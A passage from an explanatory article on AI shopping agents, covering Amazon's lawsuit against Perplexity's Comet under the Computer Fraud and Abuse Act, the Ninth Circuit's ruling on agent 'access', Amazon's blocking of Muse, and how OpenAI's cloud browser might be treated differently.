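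A valid signature shows that a request came from OpenAI's service, but not that the user wanted a particular purchase or that nobody has misled the agent. The signature also makes it easier for shops to refuse ChatGPT, so it may lose access to some that an anonymous agent could still use. The Chrome extension probably looks much more like an ordinary customer to a website, since it works in the user's own browser.

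### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over this question of identification, accusing it of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping on a customer's behalf, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep out agents that "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on its site, as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports.

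In March 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, found "strong evidence" for Amazon's claim and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off the site. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended her order before it took effect and overturned it on 4 August.

The appeal depended on the meaning of "access" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. As Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains, Amazon had to show that Perplexity itself had accessed its computers without authorisation. The judges took access to mean entering a computer system, and concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had done this with the assistant's help, so Amazon's claim was unlikely to succeed. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking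 Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously considered how the law applies to AI agents.

The court also worried about the effects of a ban. Judge Milan Smith wrote that it "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit turned down Amazon's request to reconsider.

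The ruling did not require Amazon to let agents in. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse and showing Muse's users a message that an unauthorised agent had broken the site's conditions of use. Amazon told reporters that Muse didn't identify itself and bypassed the personalised parts of its shopping pages. An Amazon spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect, because Muse's users are already Amazon customers with their own accounts. Amazon has a commercial interest in customers seeing its pages, but its concern about stored login details is still reasonable.

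The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing the company of making a claim to the appeals court that was inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. Constantin notes that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. This avoids the dispute over "access" because Amazon's customers have agreed to its conditions.

In the latest ruling, on 1 December 2026, the judge removed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). In May, before the appeal ruling, Chesney had scheduled the trial for 27 September 2027 (Miller, 2026, *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*).

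The August ruling may not protect every design equally. It concerned an assistant in a browser on the customer's own computer, so it was natural to say that the customer had entered Amazon's site. OpenAI's Chrome extension works similarly, but the company's cloud browser connects from a remote computer that OpenAI provides. A court could still decide that the customer is entering the site, though Amazon would have a stronger argument that OpenAI is.
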